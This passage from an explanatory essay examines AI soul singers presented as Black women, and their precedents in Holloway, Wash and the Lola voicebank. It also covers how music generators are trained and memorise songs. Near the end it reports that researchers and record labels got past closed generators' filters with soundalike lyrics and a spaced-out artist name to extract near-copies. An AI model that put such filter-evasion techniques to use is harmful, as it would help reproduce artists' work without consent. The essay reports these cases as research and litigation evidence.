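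Holloway told Brewster that she "almost had a nervous breakdown". She had spent years trying to make a name for herself as an entertainer, and one of the biggest records in Britain didn't credit her.

Accounts conflict over who got paid. Davoli told DJ Mag that his side had paid Salsoul an agreed $5,000, which Salsoul then called only an advance. Hartman asked for a third of the song, and Davoli later discovered that Hartman could have taken all of it. Davoli said Holloway "never saw a penny" because Salsoul owned the recording. Glenn LaRusso of Salsoul told Webb (2022), in *Story of the song*, that he had asked for a $10,000 advance and never heard back. He said the settlement that lawyers finally worked out needed Holloway's signature, and that she asked for $50,000 and a mink coat and got both.

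LaRusso's account is more believable. In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1991) column reported that RCA, Black Box's American label, had settled a claim by Holloway within the past year, and singers who settle usually get something in return. But LaRusso had an interest in making Salsoul look generous, and the claim about the mink coat depends on his word. In both accounts, Black Box's side dealt first with the owners of the recording and the song, and left Holloway, whose voice had made the sample worth taking, until last.

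Even a licensed sample didn't bring Holloway much recognition. Marky Mark and the Funky Bunch used "Love Sensation" in their 1991 hit "Good Vibrations", and she earned money from it. Around 2005, she saw Mark Wahlberg, the group's frontman, talk about the record on television without mentioning her.

Black Box's next step is closer to the present dispute than the sample was. Because of the copyright problem, the record company BMG asked for a new vocal. Newman (2014) reports in *Martha Wash* that the group hired the British singer Heather Small to replicate Holloway's phrases. Within a week the new version had replaced the old one in the shops, and it outsold every other dance record that year.

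The first version contained pieces of a recording, and nobody has found anything like that in a Sienna Rose song. With Small's vocal, Black Box kept much of the effect of Holloway's performance without using her recording, so Salsoul no longer had a recording to license. A music generator also avoids replaying anyone's record. But Black Box still had to find and hire a Black woman who could sing like Holloway, while Sienna Rose's operator probably didn't need to hire anyone.

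### Martha Wash behind other women's faces

Martha Wash had already sung a worldwide hit, "It's Raining Men", as half of the Weather Girls. Around 1990, producers paid her a flat fee to record what she believed were demos, rough versions meant to teach a song to another singer. Three dance acts then used her vocals on their finished records.

The first was Seduction, a trio that the New York producers Robert Clivillés and David Cole assembled after Wash's vocal had given them a hit. The credits listed her as a backing singer. Black Box put her on nearly every song of the album *Dreamland*, gave her no credit, and put Quinol on the cover. Clivillés and Cole then used her again in their own group, C+C Music Factory. RX Music's *Track Tales* says they spliced "Gonna Make You Sweat (Everybody Dance Now)" together from demos she had recorded five months earlier. Zelma Davis, a singer in the group,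 mimed Wash's part in the video. The song reached number one in the United States, and court papers alleged that Wash had received less than $1,000 for the session and no royalties.

Wash believed the producers hid her because she was fat. Stereogum's *Everybody Everybody (But One) Dance Now* says the reason could have been her size, age or something else. Freedom Williams, C+C's rapper, said at the time that he would "rather look at Zelma onstage". Clivillés told Newman that the accusation about weight was "ridiculous" and that Wash had turned down several invitations to join the group. Wash agrees that she declined an offer from Cole to join his production company, but denies that her refusal to tour was why they hired Davis. Even if Clivillés is right, a singer who declines to join a group hasn't agreed to let another woman mime to her voice.

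Quinol, Davis and Cole were all Black. The producers chose which Black women the public would see, and they picked slim, younger ones. Describing this history only as white people taking from Black people leaves out much of what happened to Wash.

Martha Wash sued Clivillés, Cole and Seduction's label, A&M, in July 1990, and sued over Black Box two months later. A Black Box concert in New York upset her most, she told the Los Angeles Times (*Martha Wash Gets Her Form Back*, 1990). She had often sung at the club, and when Quinol began to mime, people in the crowd recognised Wash's voice and some walked away from the stage. RCA settled in December for a sum described in court papers as "substantial", and signed her to an eight-album contract. That month she began an eight-city tour to sing the hits live. Many club owners still advertised the performer as Black Box and put Wash's name in small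 print.

A&M settled too, but the case against C+C Music Factory took longer. It is best known for a disclaimer that MTV added to the "Gonna Make You Sweat" video at the request of Sony, the group's record company. Later accounts, including WBSS Media's *Martha Wash*, say that the disclaimer resulted from a settlement and credited Wash with the vocals. But in February 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *TELEVISION/VIDEO* (1991) column described her suit as still open and said that the disclaimer credited her only with "background vocals" and Davis with "visualization". The producers still hadn't resolved their part of the case in June 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) column. WBSS Media says that all parties had settled by 1994. The reports from the time are more reliable on the order of events, so Sony probably corrected the video before it settled, and the correction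 still understated what Wash had sung.

Newman writes that Wash's suits also led to federal legislation requiring vocal credits on albums and videos. He doesn't name a statute, and there doesn't appear to be one. Labels had other reasons to be careful. In November 1990 the pop duo Milli Vanilli admitted they hadn't sung on their own records, and nine days later people who had bought albums by Milli Vanilli and Black Box began suing for consumer fraud.

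Wash's own case against C+C Music Factory and its label also rested partly on alleging deception. She sued for fraud, deceptive packaging and commercial appropriation of her voice, and told Newman that the videos were "false advertising". This is the closest parallel with Sienna Rose, because listeners can object to a false picture of the singer without knowing who really sang, as the record buyers did in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Wash Tries to Reclaim Her Voice*, a concert review from 1991, compared the new dance producers to Dr. Frankenstein for using technology to "stitch together the ostensibly perfect song". Critics of Sienna Rose later spoke in similar terms of patchworks, though the word better describes a hit spliced from Wash's demos.

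The comparison fails on redress. Clubgoers recognised Wash, labels paid her, and she could prove on stage that the voice was hers, but Sienna Rose may have no single singer to credit or pay. If TikTok users are right that the operator put a generated face over a real woman's videos, there might still be an identifiable woman involved. She would be in the opposite position to Wash, with her body on display and her face hidden.

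The arrangement also hurt one of the women on screen. Davis was 19 when she made the C+C video. She told Newman that the label and management had assured her that miming was fine, and that when she began telling the crew whose voice it was, they asked her to stop telling people. She later suffered severe depression and said that no label would work with her. An entirely AI-generated face at least avoids harming an on-screen performer in this way. Wash made peace with Cole and sang on C+C Music Factory's next album, this time appearing in the video.

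### Lola, a soul singer sold as software

In January 2004, more than 20 years before Sienna Rose, the British company Zero-G began selling Lola, an artificial Black soul singer. Lola and a male counterpart, Leon, were voicebanks, collections of recorded sounds that Yamaha's Vocaloid program used to sing whatever words and notes the user entered.

*Synthesizing Race*, by the musicologist Nina Sun Eidsheim, describes how Zero-G made voicebanks such as Lola. For each voicebank, one singer spent five days, eight hours a day, singing 60 pages of syllables such as "pel", "pep" and "lep" on three different pitches. This covered about 3,800 combinations of vowels and consonants. Editors trimmed the recordings by hand, and the software joined the pieces into words.

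Zero-G advertised the pair as the world's first virtual soul vocalists. It put the same close-up of a dark-skinned face with full lips on both boxes, flipped and tinted a different colour. The company never named the two singers, and its project manager told Eidsheim only that they were established Black studio musicians in Britain. The next voicebank, Miriam, carried the name and photograph of Miriam Stockley, a white singer who had already had a hit. Her name could help sell software, but that explains only part of why Zero-G marketed her as an individual and the Black singers just as soul vocalists.

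Jaime Brooks writes in *The Last Recording Artist* that Vocaloid software was meant to give music producers a cheap alternative to hiring session singers, and calls it "cybernetic scab labor". The first Vocaloid software cost about $200. Love made her living as a session singer, and Wash was doing similar work when she recorded her demos.

Eidsheim found that many customers didn't hear Lola as a Black woman or as the soul singer Zero-G had promised. On the company's message board, one asked whether they had bought "a British soul singer with a Japanese accent who lisps like a Spaniard". Another thought Lola worked best on wordless vowels in the style of the Italian film composer Ennio Morricone.

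She traced the problem to the recording sessions. The singer behind Lola had a Caribbean background, and studios often hired her for soul because she sounded right for it. She used the pronunciation and phrasing of soul when she sang a soul song, but Zero-G recorded her singing syllables like "pel, pep, lep", which she sang in her own accent. The company had assumed that a Black singer would sound like a soul singer whatever she sang.

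From this, Eidsheim argues more broadly that the sound of a voice comes largely from habit and training, and that no body produces a naturally Black sound. Singers notice which sounds win praise and work, and their voices adapt. Audiences then hear the result as proof of what they already believed about race.

A few forum posts are weak evidence for such a general theory. Eidsheim didn't run a listening test, and early Vocaloid sounded strange enough to confuse people about any singer. But Lola is still hard to explain if race is simply audible. A Black woman with long experience of singing soul supplied every sound, yet many listeners couldn't tell that she was Black or that she was an experienced soul singer.

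At other times people do hear a voice as Black. In *Hey Google, Talk Like Issa*, Golden Owens describes a ten-second advertisement from 2019 for a new celebrity voice on Google's digital assistant. The speaker, Issa Rae, was unseen, but the first guesses on Reddit were all Black women: Tiffany Haddish, Lizzo and Rae herself. The speaker said she now sounded "extra fly", and Owens thinks this Black American slang helped listeners hear her as Black. That fits Eidsheim's view, since slang is learned.

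If Eidsheim is right, a music generator can produce a voice that people hear as a Black woman's without copying any one Black woman. It would need the pronunciation, phrasing and ornaments of soul, which Lola's isolated syllables lacked but a generator trained on finished songs can learn. The cover picture probably also influences how people hear the voice, though nobody has tested how listeners would describe "Into the Blue" if they saw the redhead's face while it played.

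If her theory is right, the voice contains no essence of Blackness for the software to steal. But particular people still developed soul singing through years of work, and white singers have long profited from that work. Daphne Brooks, a scholar of Black women's music, has placed Amy Winehouse in a long history of white women borrowing Black women's vocal styles. Winehouse did name singers she had learned from, including Dinah Washington and Sarah Vaughan.

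Lola is the closest precedent for Sienna Rose. Both are synthetic soul voices sold with a picture of an unnamed Black woman, and neither imitates a star. But Lola is also the case with the least obvious wrong to a singer. Zero-G hired the woman whose voice it used, and after five days of reading syllables she almost certainly knew this was not an ordinary session. The company also told customers they were buying software. The remaining objections are to the packaging and the aim of replacing session singers. The cases of Wash and Holloway are better precedents for outright deception or unpaid use of a voice, and both women could point to records on which they sang.

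Lola is limited evidence of what happens to singers when such a product succeeds, because few people bought it and hardly anyone used it to make soul. Fans redrew the character as a green-eyed blonde, and Zero-G withdrew the product at the start of 2014.

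## Is an AI singer presented as Black a form of blackface, and does it matter who made it?

Zero-G hired a Black singer before it put a dark-skinned face on the Lola box, but the maker of an AI singer doesn't have to hire anybody. An act can therefore look and sound like a Black woman without any Black woman taking part. Critics call this digital blackface or compare it with minstrelsy. Whether they are right depends on what those words mean and, for several acts, on facts about the maker that nobody has established.

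### From burnt cork to reaction GIFs

Minstrel shows became popular in the United States in the 1830s and 1840s. White men blackened their faces with burnt cork, sang songs they passed off as Black music and told jokes in an exaggerated dialect. Some wore dresses and played Black women as objects of ridicule. Merriam-Webster dates blackface in these shows from the early nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth. Audiences knew the performers were white, and minstrel sheet music covers often showed them both with and without the make-up.

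Black performers also joined minstrel companies, especially after the Civil War, because minstrelsy was one of the few ways onto a professional stage, and some of them wore burnt cork too. In 1848 the Black abolitionist Frederick Douglass, writing in his newspaper, The North Star, accused white minstrels of stealing "a complexion denied to them by nature, in which to make money". The next year he saw a Black company, Gavitt's Original Ethiopian Serenaders, and wrote in the same paper that it was "something gained" that Black men could appear before a white audience in any form. But he wanted them to stop exaggerating "the exaggerations of our enemies". He still objected to the caricature when the performers were Black, even though his complaint about theft didn't apply to them.

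Joshua Lumpkin Green coined the term "digital blackface" in a 2006 master's thesis, according to *A Look into Digital Blackface, Culture Vultures, & How to Read Racism*. Green was interested in how technology lets people who aren't Black take on Black identities. One of his examples was *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, a violent video game in which the player controls a Black protagonist. The critic Lauren Michele Jackson popularized the term in 2017, when she applied it in *Teen Vogue* to white people who express strong feelings with GIFs of Black people.

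Later definitions disagree about what makes the practice wrong. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Digital blackface* limits the term to non-Black people who use the signs of Black online culture for "deception, manipulation, or exploitation". It doesn't mention stereotypes, which were central to Jackson's complaint. Alemoru, in *AI rappers, digital Blackface and the death of creativity*, focuses on gain. Her full definition describes people who benefit without having to be Black "or hire a Black person", a condition that shorter quotations leave out.

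A critic might therefore need to show that the maker is an outsider, that the act is a caricature, that somebody gains from it, or that it misleads people. Minstrelsy usually met the first three conditions, but it didn't usually mislead its audiences.

Someone of the same race can still be an outsider. *The Rise of Digital Misogynoir-Face* (2022), a University of Washington master's thesis, argues that Black men have used a kind of blackface against Black women. Misogynoir means misogyny aimed at Black women. The thesis discusses Martin Lawrence's Sheneneh and Tyler Perry's Madea, comic characters who are Black women played by Black men.

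Some philosophers doubt the idea of digital blackface. In *The truth about digital blackface*, Whittaker argues that the usual theories rest on bad philosophy. A related essay on the website Aesthetics for Birds says that memes of Black people aren't "disguises", because the white people who share them have no core of whiteness underneath. This argument is fair for GIFs, since someone who sends a clip of a laughing woman isn't claiming to be her. It works less well for Sienna Rose, whose operator has told the public that a particular Black woman sings these songs. That claim would be false even if race were entirely a matter of convention.

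### FN Meka's owners and its voice

FN Meka, a virtual rapper whom Capitol Records signed and dropped in August 2022, is the clearest case of caricature. The animated character had gold grills and a septum piercing, and Hearing Things also describes a robotic jaw and a green mohawk of locs. It had more than ten million TikTok followers. Its songs used the n-word and joked about running from the police, and one social media post showed a prison officer beating the character.

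On 23 August the activist group Industry Blackout called FN Meka "a direct insult to the Black community". Music Business Worldwide's *Capitol drops ‘robot rapper’ FN Meka* quotes the group's statement, in which it described the character as a collection of gross stereotypes and of mannerisms that came from Black artists. The group also contrasted FN Meka with Gunna, a Black rapper featured on the single "Florida Water", who it said was in jail for rapping the same kind of lyrics. This was overstated, because Gunna was awaiting trial in Georgia on a racketeering charge, though the prosecutors did cite lyrics as evidence. The contrast still has some force, since a virtual character can't be prosecuted over its lyrics.

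Industry Blackout demanded an apology and wanted the money spent on the project to go to charities for young Black artists and to marketing Capitol's Black acts. Capitol dropped FN Meka two hours later, less than two weeks after announcing the signing. It apologised for not "asking enough questions about equity and the creative process behind it". Fortune (2022) reported that the single disappeared from streaming services. Capitol had paid no advance, so dropping the act probably cost it little.

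Neither publicly identified founder of Factory New, the company behind FN Meka, was Black. Alemoru describes Anthony Martini as white and Brandon Le as Asian. Martini told the New York Times that the character was "not this malicious plan of white executives" and that he was the only white person on a diverse team.

The team had also used a Black performer, and FN Meka, the best-known early case of AI blackface, seems to have involved very little AI. Factory New had said that AI generated the lyrics and music, but in VICE's *We Spoke to the Actual Artist Behind FN Meka*, the Houston rapper Kyle The Hooligan said that he wrote and performed the first three songs himself and then raised the pitch of his voice. "It wasn't no AI," he said. Martini soon conceded this in a statement that The FADER (2022) printed in full. He said that humans had always written and performed FN Meka's vocals, that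 these were "black voices", and that his earlier remarks about AI were meant "to create intrigue".

Kyle said that Le had promised him a share in the character, then stopped replying and never paid him. He learned about the record deal from the news. "They got that pass because I was involved," he told VICE. Martini answered that artists on the project were always paid fairly during his time there, which began in early 2020. That is hard to reconcile with Kyle's recollection that a payment due in 2021 never came. According to Complete Music Update (2022), Martini had also claimed that Kyle spearheaded the project, but someone leading it would probably have known about the record deal before it was in the news.

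Kyle's part in FN Meka complicates the question of who made it. A Black man wrote and sang the early songs, but he did so in the style of 6ix9ine, a Latino rapper, because Factory New wanted that sound. Others owned the character and decided what it would post. Under Alemoru's definition, hiring Kyle might have cleared the company of blackface if it had paid him and kept its promises, but that would not have made the picture of the prison beating any better.

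Martini asked why people who disliked the lyrics weren't angry about rap lyrics in general. Alemoru took this as contempt for rap, but one answer is that many listeners accept the n-word from a Black rapper who uses his own name, because he belongs to the group the word was meant to degrade. FN Meka's songs came out under a cartoon's name, and Kyle told VICE that he had meant to keep his part quiet to keep it separate from his own career. Listeners couldn't know that a Black man had written the songs, and the company's owners stood to profit from a slur that had never targeted them.

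### Shayla Dunn and the fake concert

Shayla Dunn came across as a realistic singer, not a cartoon. Her debut album, *I'm Different*, was among more than 100 submissions that SoulTracks, a soul and R&B website, received in one week in late October 2025. The publicity sheet said she grew up outside Hartford, Connecticut. Chris Rizik, the site's founder, heard something of Anita Baker, Phyllis Hyman and Regina Belle in the record and wrote a glowing review.

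Rizik then looked for background on her and became uneasy, as he recounts in SoulTracks' *The fresh singer we fell for was really A.I* (2025). The few photographs looked slightly unreal, and she had almost no social media. A "live" video from a Hartford venue called The Webster turned out to be a studio recording with canned applause and no footage of her singing. The venue's history did not list her on the bill that night. Rizik deleted the review and asked her promoter, the producer and radio personality Chris Clay, whether she was real. A day later Clay admitted she was AI-generated.

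Clay said the voice came from a real Hartford singer, also called Shayla Dunn, whom he had recorded for hours to train the software. He had used AI to create the virtual singer's appearance and had written her songs with two collaborators, Leni Holmes and Tslane Henry. If this is true, the virtual Dunn is more like Lola than like Sienna Rose, because one woman supplied the voice and could have agreed terms for its use. But SoulTracks could not verify that the Hartford singer exists. Dukes (2025), in *Our collective trust was breached by “A.I.” artist promoter*, adds that if she does exist and didn't know what Clay was doing, "that is a big problem".

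Clay also said that he "never planned to fool anyone". Rizik didn't believe him, and it is hard to think of another reason to add applause to a concert that never took place. Clay's better argument was that people mainly want good music, and Rizik admitted that the album was "pretty good".

In Dukes's summary, the singer Sy Smith saw Dunn as another example of the commodification and caricature of Black artists, particularly Black women. The commodification is easy to see, because Clay set out to build an artist who could compete in independent music and invented a Black woman with a hometown and a "rich, soulful tone" to do it. The evidence for caricature is weaker. Some SoulTracks readers called the vocals shallow, but Rizik, who knows the genre well, took the album for the work of a gifted newcomer, and neither article describes anything in it that resembles FN Meka's slurs. Smith could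 reply that a stock soul singer is a caricature, even a flattering one. That stretches the word, though it does describe how little of a person there was behind the publicity.

Neither SoulTracks article mentions Clay's race, and Smith's view, as Dukes summarizes it, doesn't depend on his race. Clay would be an outsider under the argument about misogynoir, whatever his race, because he is a man. But that argument is about parody, and Clay wanted people to admire Dunn.

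Dukes worries most about new singers. Some used to send SoulTracks a selfie, an audio file and a two-paragraph press release, and if the music was good, that was enough. He says it no longer will be. "Clay bought himself, but everyone's going to pay," he writes. Independent soul singers now have to prove that they exist, and that burden is the same whether Clay is Black or white.

### What Sienna Rose's change of race shows

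In the autumn of 2025, Sienna Rose's operator replaced a white redhead with a Black woman, treating race as something to adjust. That can reasonably offend people even if they know nothing else about the act. Whether it was a form of blackface depends on who made the change. A white operator would have been adopting a Black identity, while a Black woman might have been abandoning a white persona, perhaps one she had tried because Black artists have often struggled to be heard in folk, country and pop.

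The sequence counts slightly against the idea that a Black woman created Sienna Rose to represent herself, because she would have had little reason to start with a redhead. It doesn't help much in distinguishing a white producer from a Black one who was testing the market.

Caricature is also hard to find in Sienna Rose's music or biography. SZA complained in March 2026 that the Black music AI was producing was "stereotypical struggle music", Skiddle reports, but Sienna Rose's critics more often find her songs bland. Her biography presents her as a warm, soulful woman, a familiar type that human neo-soul singers and their labels also use.

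If a white man does run Sienna Rose, there is a precedent in American radio. In the 1940s a white actor, Marlin Hurt, played a Black maid called Beulah, who became popular enough to get her own comedy show in 1945. Listeners heard a white man's voice as a Black woman's. But the show had Hurt's name in its title, and Beulah was an obvious stereotype, whereas Sienna Rose has a hidden maker and a much milder image. After Hurt died, the Black actress Hattie McDaniel took over the part in 1947. A Black woman was finally being paid for the role, but Beulah was still a cheerful maid in a white household, and some Black critics kept objecting to her.

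### Xania Monet and Telisha Jones

Xania Monet's creator is publicly known to be Telisha Jones, a Black poet from Mississippi who writes the lyrics and generates the music with Suno. By early November 2025, Jones had released 44 songs on Spotify in about four months, nearly as many as Sienna Rose's operator released in ten weeks.

"How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached number one on Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales chart and number 20 on its Hot R&B Songs chart. It then became the first AI song to enter a Billboard radio chart, at number 30 on Adult R&B Airplay. "Let Go, Let God" reached number three on Hot Gospel Songs. The radio position, though the lowest, is the most meaningful because it reflects what stations choose to play. So few people still buy downloads that a song can top a genre's sales chart with modest sales. About 15 stations had started playing the song, according to Barrett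 Media.

Jones signed with Hallwood Media, run by the former Interscope executive Neil Jacobson. LaineyGossip notes that the $3 million in the headlines is what the bidding reportedly reached, so the contract may be worth a different amount.

Kehlani was furious, saying that nobody would "ever be able to justify AI to me" and adding, "I'm sorry, I don't respect it" (McCall Online, 2025). Kehlani also felt that Jones was doing "none of the work". *Who Owns The Beat?* (Little, 2025) quotes another post in which Kehlani felt sad for newcomers losing their space to "a computer program" that had studied real artists "even down to the voice".

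Kehlani's phrase "none of the work" unfairly overlooks Jones's lyrics, but it is close to true of the singing and playing, which are much of what Kehlani does for a living. Complex's *Kehlani and SZA Blast AI Musician's $3 Million Record Deal* calls Jones "the real voice behind Monet", though nobody hears her voice on the records. Kehlani's criticism does not refer to Jones's race, and all of it would apply equally to a white man's project.

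SZA did bring race into it when she asked why anyone would "devalue our music" and suspected that "they wouldn't do this w another genre". But she was criticizing the music business, and her suspicion could be correct even if Jones is Black. The evidence for that is mixed. Breaking Rust had its country hit two months later, so soul and R&B aren't the only genres affected. But SZA was talking about a large record deal, and chart success doesn't show whether labels would pay as much for an AI country singer.

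Jones's defenders say AI gives a poet who can't sing a way to be heard. According to LaineyGossip, she told the broadcaster Gayle King that she has no singing voice and regards Monet as an AI version of herself. Her manager, Romel Murphy, says 90 percent of the lyrics are her own true stories and the rest come from friends and her community. "AI doesn't replace the artist," he told CNN, as quoted by BET. Martini made a similar argument in 2022, saying virtual performers give a chance to talented people whom labels reject for their age or looks. FN Meka was a poor example because the character became famous while Kyle did not, but Jones gave interviews, acknowledged using the software and got the deal, which makes her a much better one.

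The defence also answers the complaint about people who take on a Black identity without having to live with it, because Jones writes about her own life.

But a poet who couldn't sing had other options before Suno. LaineyGossip repeats a social media user's question about why Jones didn't work as a songwriter. She could have offered her songs to singers or paid one to record them, and for R&B and gospel that singer might well have been a Black woman. Martha Wash recorded demos for other people, and a Suno subscription can now do much the same job. Suno lets Jones be heard, but it may have taken paid work from another Black woman. It's also possible that no singer lost work, because Jones might never have been able to afford one or persuade one to take her songs.

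LaineyGossip also asks whether Monet would have risen as fast if she were a human with a different body or background. The producers who hid Wash chose slimmer women to lip-sync to her voice. Jones chose Monet's face herself, which is fairer to her than what the producers did to Wash, but designing a face still doesn't help a human singer whose looks a label dislikes.

In a Barrett Media column defending Monet, the radio executive Ken Johnson addresses "those of us in Black media" and praises Jones's "lived experience", then reveals in the last lines that ChatGPT wrote the whole article. Johnson presumably agreed with every word, but readers who feel that the disclosure changes something about the column will understand why some listeners feel the same about Monet's songs, even though Jones, unlike Johnson, writes her own words.

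### Solomon Ray, IngaRose and Emma

Solomon Ray, an AI gospel singer presented as a soulful Black man from Mississippi, reached the top of Billboard's gospel download chart in November 2025. His creator is Christopher Townsend, a Black rapper from Mississippi who performs as Topher. As with Jones, the charge that an outsider is profiting from a Black identity is weak. Christian musicians still attacked the project, arguing that software does not have the Holy Spirit.

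It is less clear who made IngaRose, an AI act presented as a female R&B and soul singer, which topped the US and global iTunes charts in April 2026 with "Celebrate Me". Reporters attribute the act to Dallas Little, a producer in Greenville, South Carolina, whom they also credit with the AI blues singer Eddie Dalton. They base this on similar production methods and release patterns, not on a public admission. Little's race is also not established, so neither side of the blackface argument can use the act as an example. IngaRose is more open than Sienna Rose about using AI. The act's Instagram profile says that people wrote the lyrics and Suno refined the songs, although someone who only hears the music won't see that.

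The argument spread beyond music in November 2026, when the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, a talking video avatar with a Black woman's face. Hill (2026) reported in *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* that critics were calling it digital blackface within days. Courtney Goffney, the actress whose likeness it uses, had auditioned for the job and licensed her face. She told Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, that she was happy to be the person behind Emma. The avatar never claims to be human, according to Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026).

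Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that the actress consented and was paid, but asks who took part in the company's decision to make the face Black. Schlosser (2026), in *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*, names three founders, the former Apple researchers Fangchang Ma, Edward Zhang and Karren Yang, but their names don't show who made that choice or whom they consulted. Jalloh argues that outsiders treat a company's silence as an answer because they can't check its hiring. They may well do so, but silence is weak evidence because Sienna Rose's operator could be hiding out of embarrassment, for legal reasons or from fear of abuse, and a Black woman could have any of those motives.

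### What would change if the maker came forward

Most definitions of blackface would not apply if Sienna Rose's operator turned out to be a Black woman. The charge would be much stronger against a white man, who would meet the Media Manipulation Casebook's definition even without using a stereotype, because he would have deceived people.

The race that matters here is that of whoever controls the persona and keeps the money. Involving a Black session singer or lyricist wouldn't settle the question, as Kyle The Hooligan's experience shows. Even a Black maker wouldn't be free to use whatever image they liked, for the reason Douglass gave in 1849, though a joke or slur can mean something different when it comes from a member of the group it is about.

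The complaints about taking, lost income and deception don't depend on the maker's race. Inventing a concert at The Webster, for example, would have been just as wrong whether the promoter was Black or white.

Focusing on individual makers can also hide a broader problem that LaineyGossip raises, which is that anyone can now give an AI singer whatever race and sex seem likely to sell. The producer Timbaland, a Black man, has launched an AI pop singer called TaTa, whom LaineyGossip describes as "undoubtedly Asian". Nobody would call that blackface, but much the same objection applies, since he stands to earn money from the image of an Asian woman without employing one.

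## Are Black singers' recordings used to make AI soul music?

Black singers' recordings were almost certainly used to train at least the best-known music generators. Suno has said in court that it built its models from millions of recordings and took training audio from YouTube, and Udio has admitted using YouTube audio too. Neither company has published a list of songs, but one collecting music on that scale is very unlikely to have missed the Black women who made soul popular around the world. It is much harder to show how much one singer's work contributes to one new song.

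### How a generator learns to sing soul

A music generator usually starts by compressing each recording, because digital audio stores tens of thousands of measurements per second, too many for software to learn from easily. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes two main designs. In one, the compressed recording is a string of tokens, numbered codes that stand for short pieces of sound, and the model learns to predict the next token. MusicGen, an instrumental generator that Meta released in 2023, reduces each second of sound from 32,000 measurements to 200 tokens.

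If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are a recording's tokens, and *c* is a description such as "slow neo-soul, electric piano", the model's estimate of how likely the whole recording is comes to

P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *c*) × P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *c*) × …

During training, the software predicts each token from the description and the tokens before it, then checks the prediction against the real recording. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token slightly more likely. Over many recordings, the weights come to capture what soul records have in common, such as how a singer slides up to a note or comes in behind the beat. To make a new song, the software picks one likely token after another and converts the tokens back into sound.

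The other design is diffusion. The software adds random noise to compressed recordings, and the model learns to remove it. To make a song, the model starts with pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. Many recent systems use one model to plan the song and another to fill in the sound.

Neither process pastes in pieces of old records, and a model's weights are probably too small to hold a full copy of all the music it learned from. MusicGen, for example, learned from about 20,000 hours of licensed music. At 200 tokens a second, that is 14.4 billion tokens, or about 20 gigabytes, while the largest MusicGen model takes up about 6.6 gigabytes at the usual precision. The model could still hold some songs, and music generators do sometimes reproduce songs from their training data.

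Researchers call a model's reproduction of its training songs memorisation, and how much they find depends on the test. *YuE* (2025), a paper by the developers of the open song generator of that name, compared 1,200 training songs with what the model made when given a clip and the original lyrics. Even the closest matches were less alike than two versions of the same song, and the paper concluded that YuE recombines patterns instead of copying. But *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers later got YuE to reproduce songs by giving it the songs' lyrics. The same researchers got past the filters on closed systems such as Suno with nonsense that sounds like the original words, for example "Bob's confetti" for Eminem's "mom's spaghetti".

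Vohra and colleagues studied the internal activity of ACE-Step 1.5, another open generator. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, a fifth of them R&B acts, and disguised any mention of the artist's own name. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified the right artist 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing and 8.5 percent for a classifier that only counted words. Some of this signal reached the finished audio, from which a classifier identified the right artist 11 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the artists' real recordings.

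A generator can associate a way of writing with a particular artist even when nobody has named her. The researchers trained the audio classifier on generated songs, so its result shows only that songs made from one artist's lyrics have something in common, which might just be the words. It doesn't show that the songs sound like her. ACE-Step is also a different generator from Suno, and Sienna Rose's lyrics appear to be new.

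### Training, prompting and cloning

People who say that AI stole a singer's voice may mean that a company trained a music generator on her recordings, that a user asked one for music in the style she sings in, or that somebody cloned her voice. Any of these can happen without the others.

An AI music company chooses its training recordings before any user types a prompt, and a singer's share may be a few dozen songs among millions. If she didn't agree to their use, her complaint is against the company, whatever genre its customers make. She may have trouble finding out whether her recordings were used. Of the 105 entries in the tables of systems that Modrzejewski and colleagues compiled, 43 list no training source more specific than in-house or web-collected data, including those for the two leading commercial products.

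Sienna Rose's operator probably made her music by prompting an AI model. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) points out that many different pieces of music fit one description, so the results tend towards an average of what fits. That would explain why listeners hear half a dozen singers in Sienna Rose, and why so many find her generic.

A prompt can be so narrow that only one performer fits it. The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* reproduces a prompt from the record labels' lawsuit against Suno that specified Motown, falsetto and a "famous male singer and dancer, king of pop". Suno produced something very like Michael Jackson's "Thriller". In their 2024 complaint against Udio, the labels said they typed Mariah Carey's name with spaces between the letters, along with hints about her vocal range and the holidays, and got a song that resembled "All I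 Want for Christmas Is You". The labels were trying to get copies, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users get them, but they are good evidence that the recordings were in the training data. Carey, who is biracial, is one of the few women in R&B for whom the public evidence is this specific.

Someone can clone a singer's voice by training a small model on her isolated vocals or by processing another person's singing until it resembles hers. The dispute over Haven's "I Run" became the best-known one about a singer's voice, partly because people disagreed about whether the voice was a clone.

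### Jorja Smith and "I Run"

Haven is a British project by the producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue. Its song "I Run" spread on TikTok with an uncredited female vocal that many people took for Jorja Smith's. According to Stereogum, Walker maintains that the voice is his own, processed with Suno. The producers said they had asked the software for "soulful vocal samples" and had not mentioned Smith, Music Business Worldwide reports.

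FAMM, the independent label that Smith owns, replied on Instagram on 29 November 2025. Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* quotes its accusation that "AI was used to manipulate the vocal into sounding like Jorja Smith". FAMM also believed that AI had written the words and melody after being trained on Smith's catalogue. It said that Haven had used four distributors to get around takedowns. Once the song was popular, Haven's team asked whether Smith would appear on a remix. FAMM took this as an attempt "to legitimise the track" and ignored the request.

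Complete Music Update asked whether Walker had steered Suno towards Smith, whether Suno had turned "soulful" and "female" into something like her without that steering, or whether the resemblance was a coincidence. If Walker steered it, he cloned her, but if he didn't, the more likely explanation is that Suno was trained on a lot of music by Smith or singers like her.

The best evidence of intent is the marketing. The Guardian found that many of Haven's posts promoting the song carried the tag #jorjasmith, which suggests the producers expected people to hear Jorja Smith in it. But they may have noticed the resemblance only after making the song, and then decided to use it.

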